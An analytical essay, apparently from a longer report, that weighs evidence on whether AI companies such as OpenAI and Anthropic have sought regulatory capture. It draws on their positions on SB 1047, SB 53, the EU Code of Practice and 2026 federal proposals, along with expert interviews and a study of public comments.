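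### Why AI rules might be easy to capture

Metcalf (2025) gives the fullest warning about AI, arguing in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that safety rules have enormous potential for capture and could let powerful companies enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites three of Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

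All three also apply to corrosive capture. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to justify a strict rule, or play it down to avoid one. The argument shows that the industry has unusual power over the rules without showing how it will use that power.

Dickinson would rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and liability for harm, and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any law written specifically for AI. General laws are harder for one industry to capture, but they mostly work after someone has suffered harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be a pandemic.

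Other industries could also capture an AI regulator. Ball notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, any of whom might try to use the regulator for protection. These groups would have more reason than AI developers to ask for a test of need, as hospitals did.

### What AI companies asked for, 2023–2025

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. This is the best evidence that an incumbent wanted an entry barrier. But that month OpenAI also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* recounts that OpenAI had also lobbied in Europe to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category.

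In autumn 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, replied that not every safety rule is capture and that even challengers were asking governments to intervene.

Companies then had to take a position on an actual bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic first asked for large changes, including the removal of most penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a recent entrant, supported the bill.

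Three of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were behind it. If the bill would have protected incumbents, these companies either misjudged their own interests or expected its burdens to outweigh the protection. Their opposition doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to small developers.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal protection from state AI laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, nearly the opposite of what he had requested in 2023. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

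Companies were also divided over SB 53, California's narrower law. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

Most of the early campaign money came from opponents of state regulation. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

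### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller developers, including from SB 53's main duties, and he made much the same point in 2026. In the first reply, he added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

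The point about customers applies to startups that build apps on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could still gain from excluding startups that train competing models. The exemption is the better reply because it covers both kinds of startup. It is also on the public record, whereas Sacks offered little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Sacks could still argue that Anthropic frightened the public into demanding laws, but the third step of the test is a problem for that argument because the public had other reasons to worry. In a Pew poll that the R Street Institute cites, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high.

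### The positions of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI moved back towards stricter rules by asking Congress for evaluation gates. As in 2023, whether such gates would exclude small developers depends on the threshold.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked the following month, is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would not do this. The draft might therefore make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under current law. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic wanting to protect itself after being a target of the executive branch.

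But the draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and the use of AI to automate AI research. A company that only wanted to avoid duties would have had little reason to add these.

| Company | Rules it asked for or supported | Rules it opposed or tried to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing (2023), EU Code (2025), mandatory testing (2026) | EU "high risk" category, SB 1047, state AI laws |
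| Anthropic | SB 1047 after amendments, SB 53, EU Code, its own federal framework (2026) | Early penalties in SB 1047, powers to block models (2026 draft) |
| Google | EU Code | SB 1047 |
| Meta | | SB 1047, EU Code |
| xAI | SB 1047, safety chapter of the EU Code | Other chapters of the EU Code |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | | SB 1047 |

### What policy experts feared

Companies' public positions may differ from what they say in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities and civil society. They excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI.

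Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet made enough money from AI to need protection. The other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large revenues to protect. The second applies less to companies just behind the frontier, which can train models for far less.

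In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, for example by framing the debate as a race with China. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and industry influence over academic research in 10. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

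Startups lobby for weaker rules too. Two experts mentioned Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from duties under the EU's AI Act.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes widespread interference by industry with the complicity of governments. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* objects that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry. Both criticisms concern companies that escape binding rules, rather than startups that can't afford to meet them.

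### The evidence in public comments

Companies could also capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that companies, universities, individuals and others sent to American agencies about 40 proposed AI policies and requests for information. The researchers used language models to extract the evidence cited in each comment and checked samples by hand.

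Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had almost ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

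Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. They measured what commenters supplied but did not test whether agencies followed it. An agency might give four citations from Google more weight than ten from a university. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

### Barriers or weaker rules

The American record gives little support to the charge that large AI companies have shaped regulation to create barriers to entry. The state laws don't require models to pass a test before release, so they create no such barrier. The charge could hold later if Congress adopted OpenAI's evaluation gates without exempting small developers.

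Corrosive capture is more plausible. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill with the strictest duties, and California replaced it with a weaker one. Several companies have also asked for a federal law that would override state rules. Carpenter and Moss describe the same tactic in banking, where federal agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

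They also argue that this pattern is likely because companies of every size can agree to ask for fewer rules, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others.

Still, the case for corrosive capture is incomplete. Newsom gave reasons of his own for vetoing SB 1047, and some independent experts shared them. People also disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Almost all mentioned preventing harm, but the goals also included innovation. Someone who thinks SB 1047 would have done more harm than good will not regard its defeat as capture.

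### When a company wants a rule that helps it

A company may sincerely want a rule that also happens to benefit it. An AI developer whose staff fear a catastrophe would ask for testing whether or not it hurt rivals more. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, such lobbying is capture only if the company knowingly pushes the rule away from the public interest.

It is hard to tell whether a company's support for regulation is sincere, and sincere support can also be self-interested. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since this costs them little and forces competitors to match it. Something similar may have happened in the textile industry. The economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they had paid to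 comply, and suggested that the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could have stopped for other reasons, including broad public support for the limits.

Those who allege capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that do so. An investor in startups has as much to gain from weak rules as an incumbent might from strict ones.

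The details of a proposal are therefore better evidence of regulatory capture than the motives of its supporters. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would ask for low thresholds, tests that only it could run, and exemptions for models already on sale. Anthropic's June 2026 framework instead set its revenue and spending thresholds high enough to spare small developers. But those thresholds don't show whether the duties on larger developers are strict enough, and Anthropic's October draft is weakest on that point.
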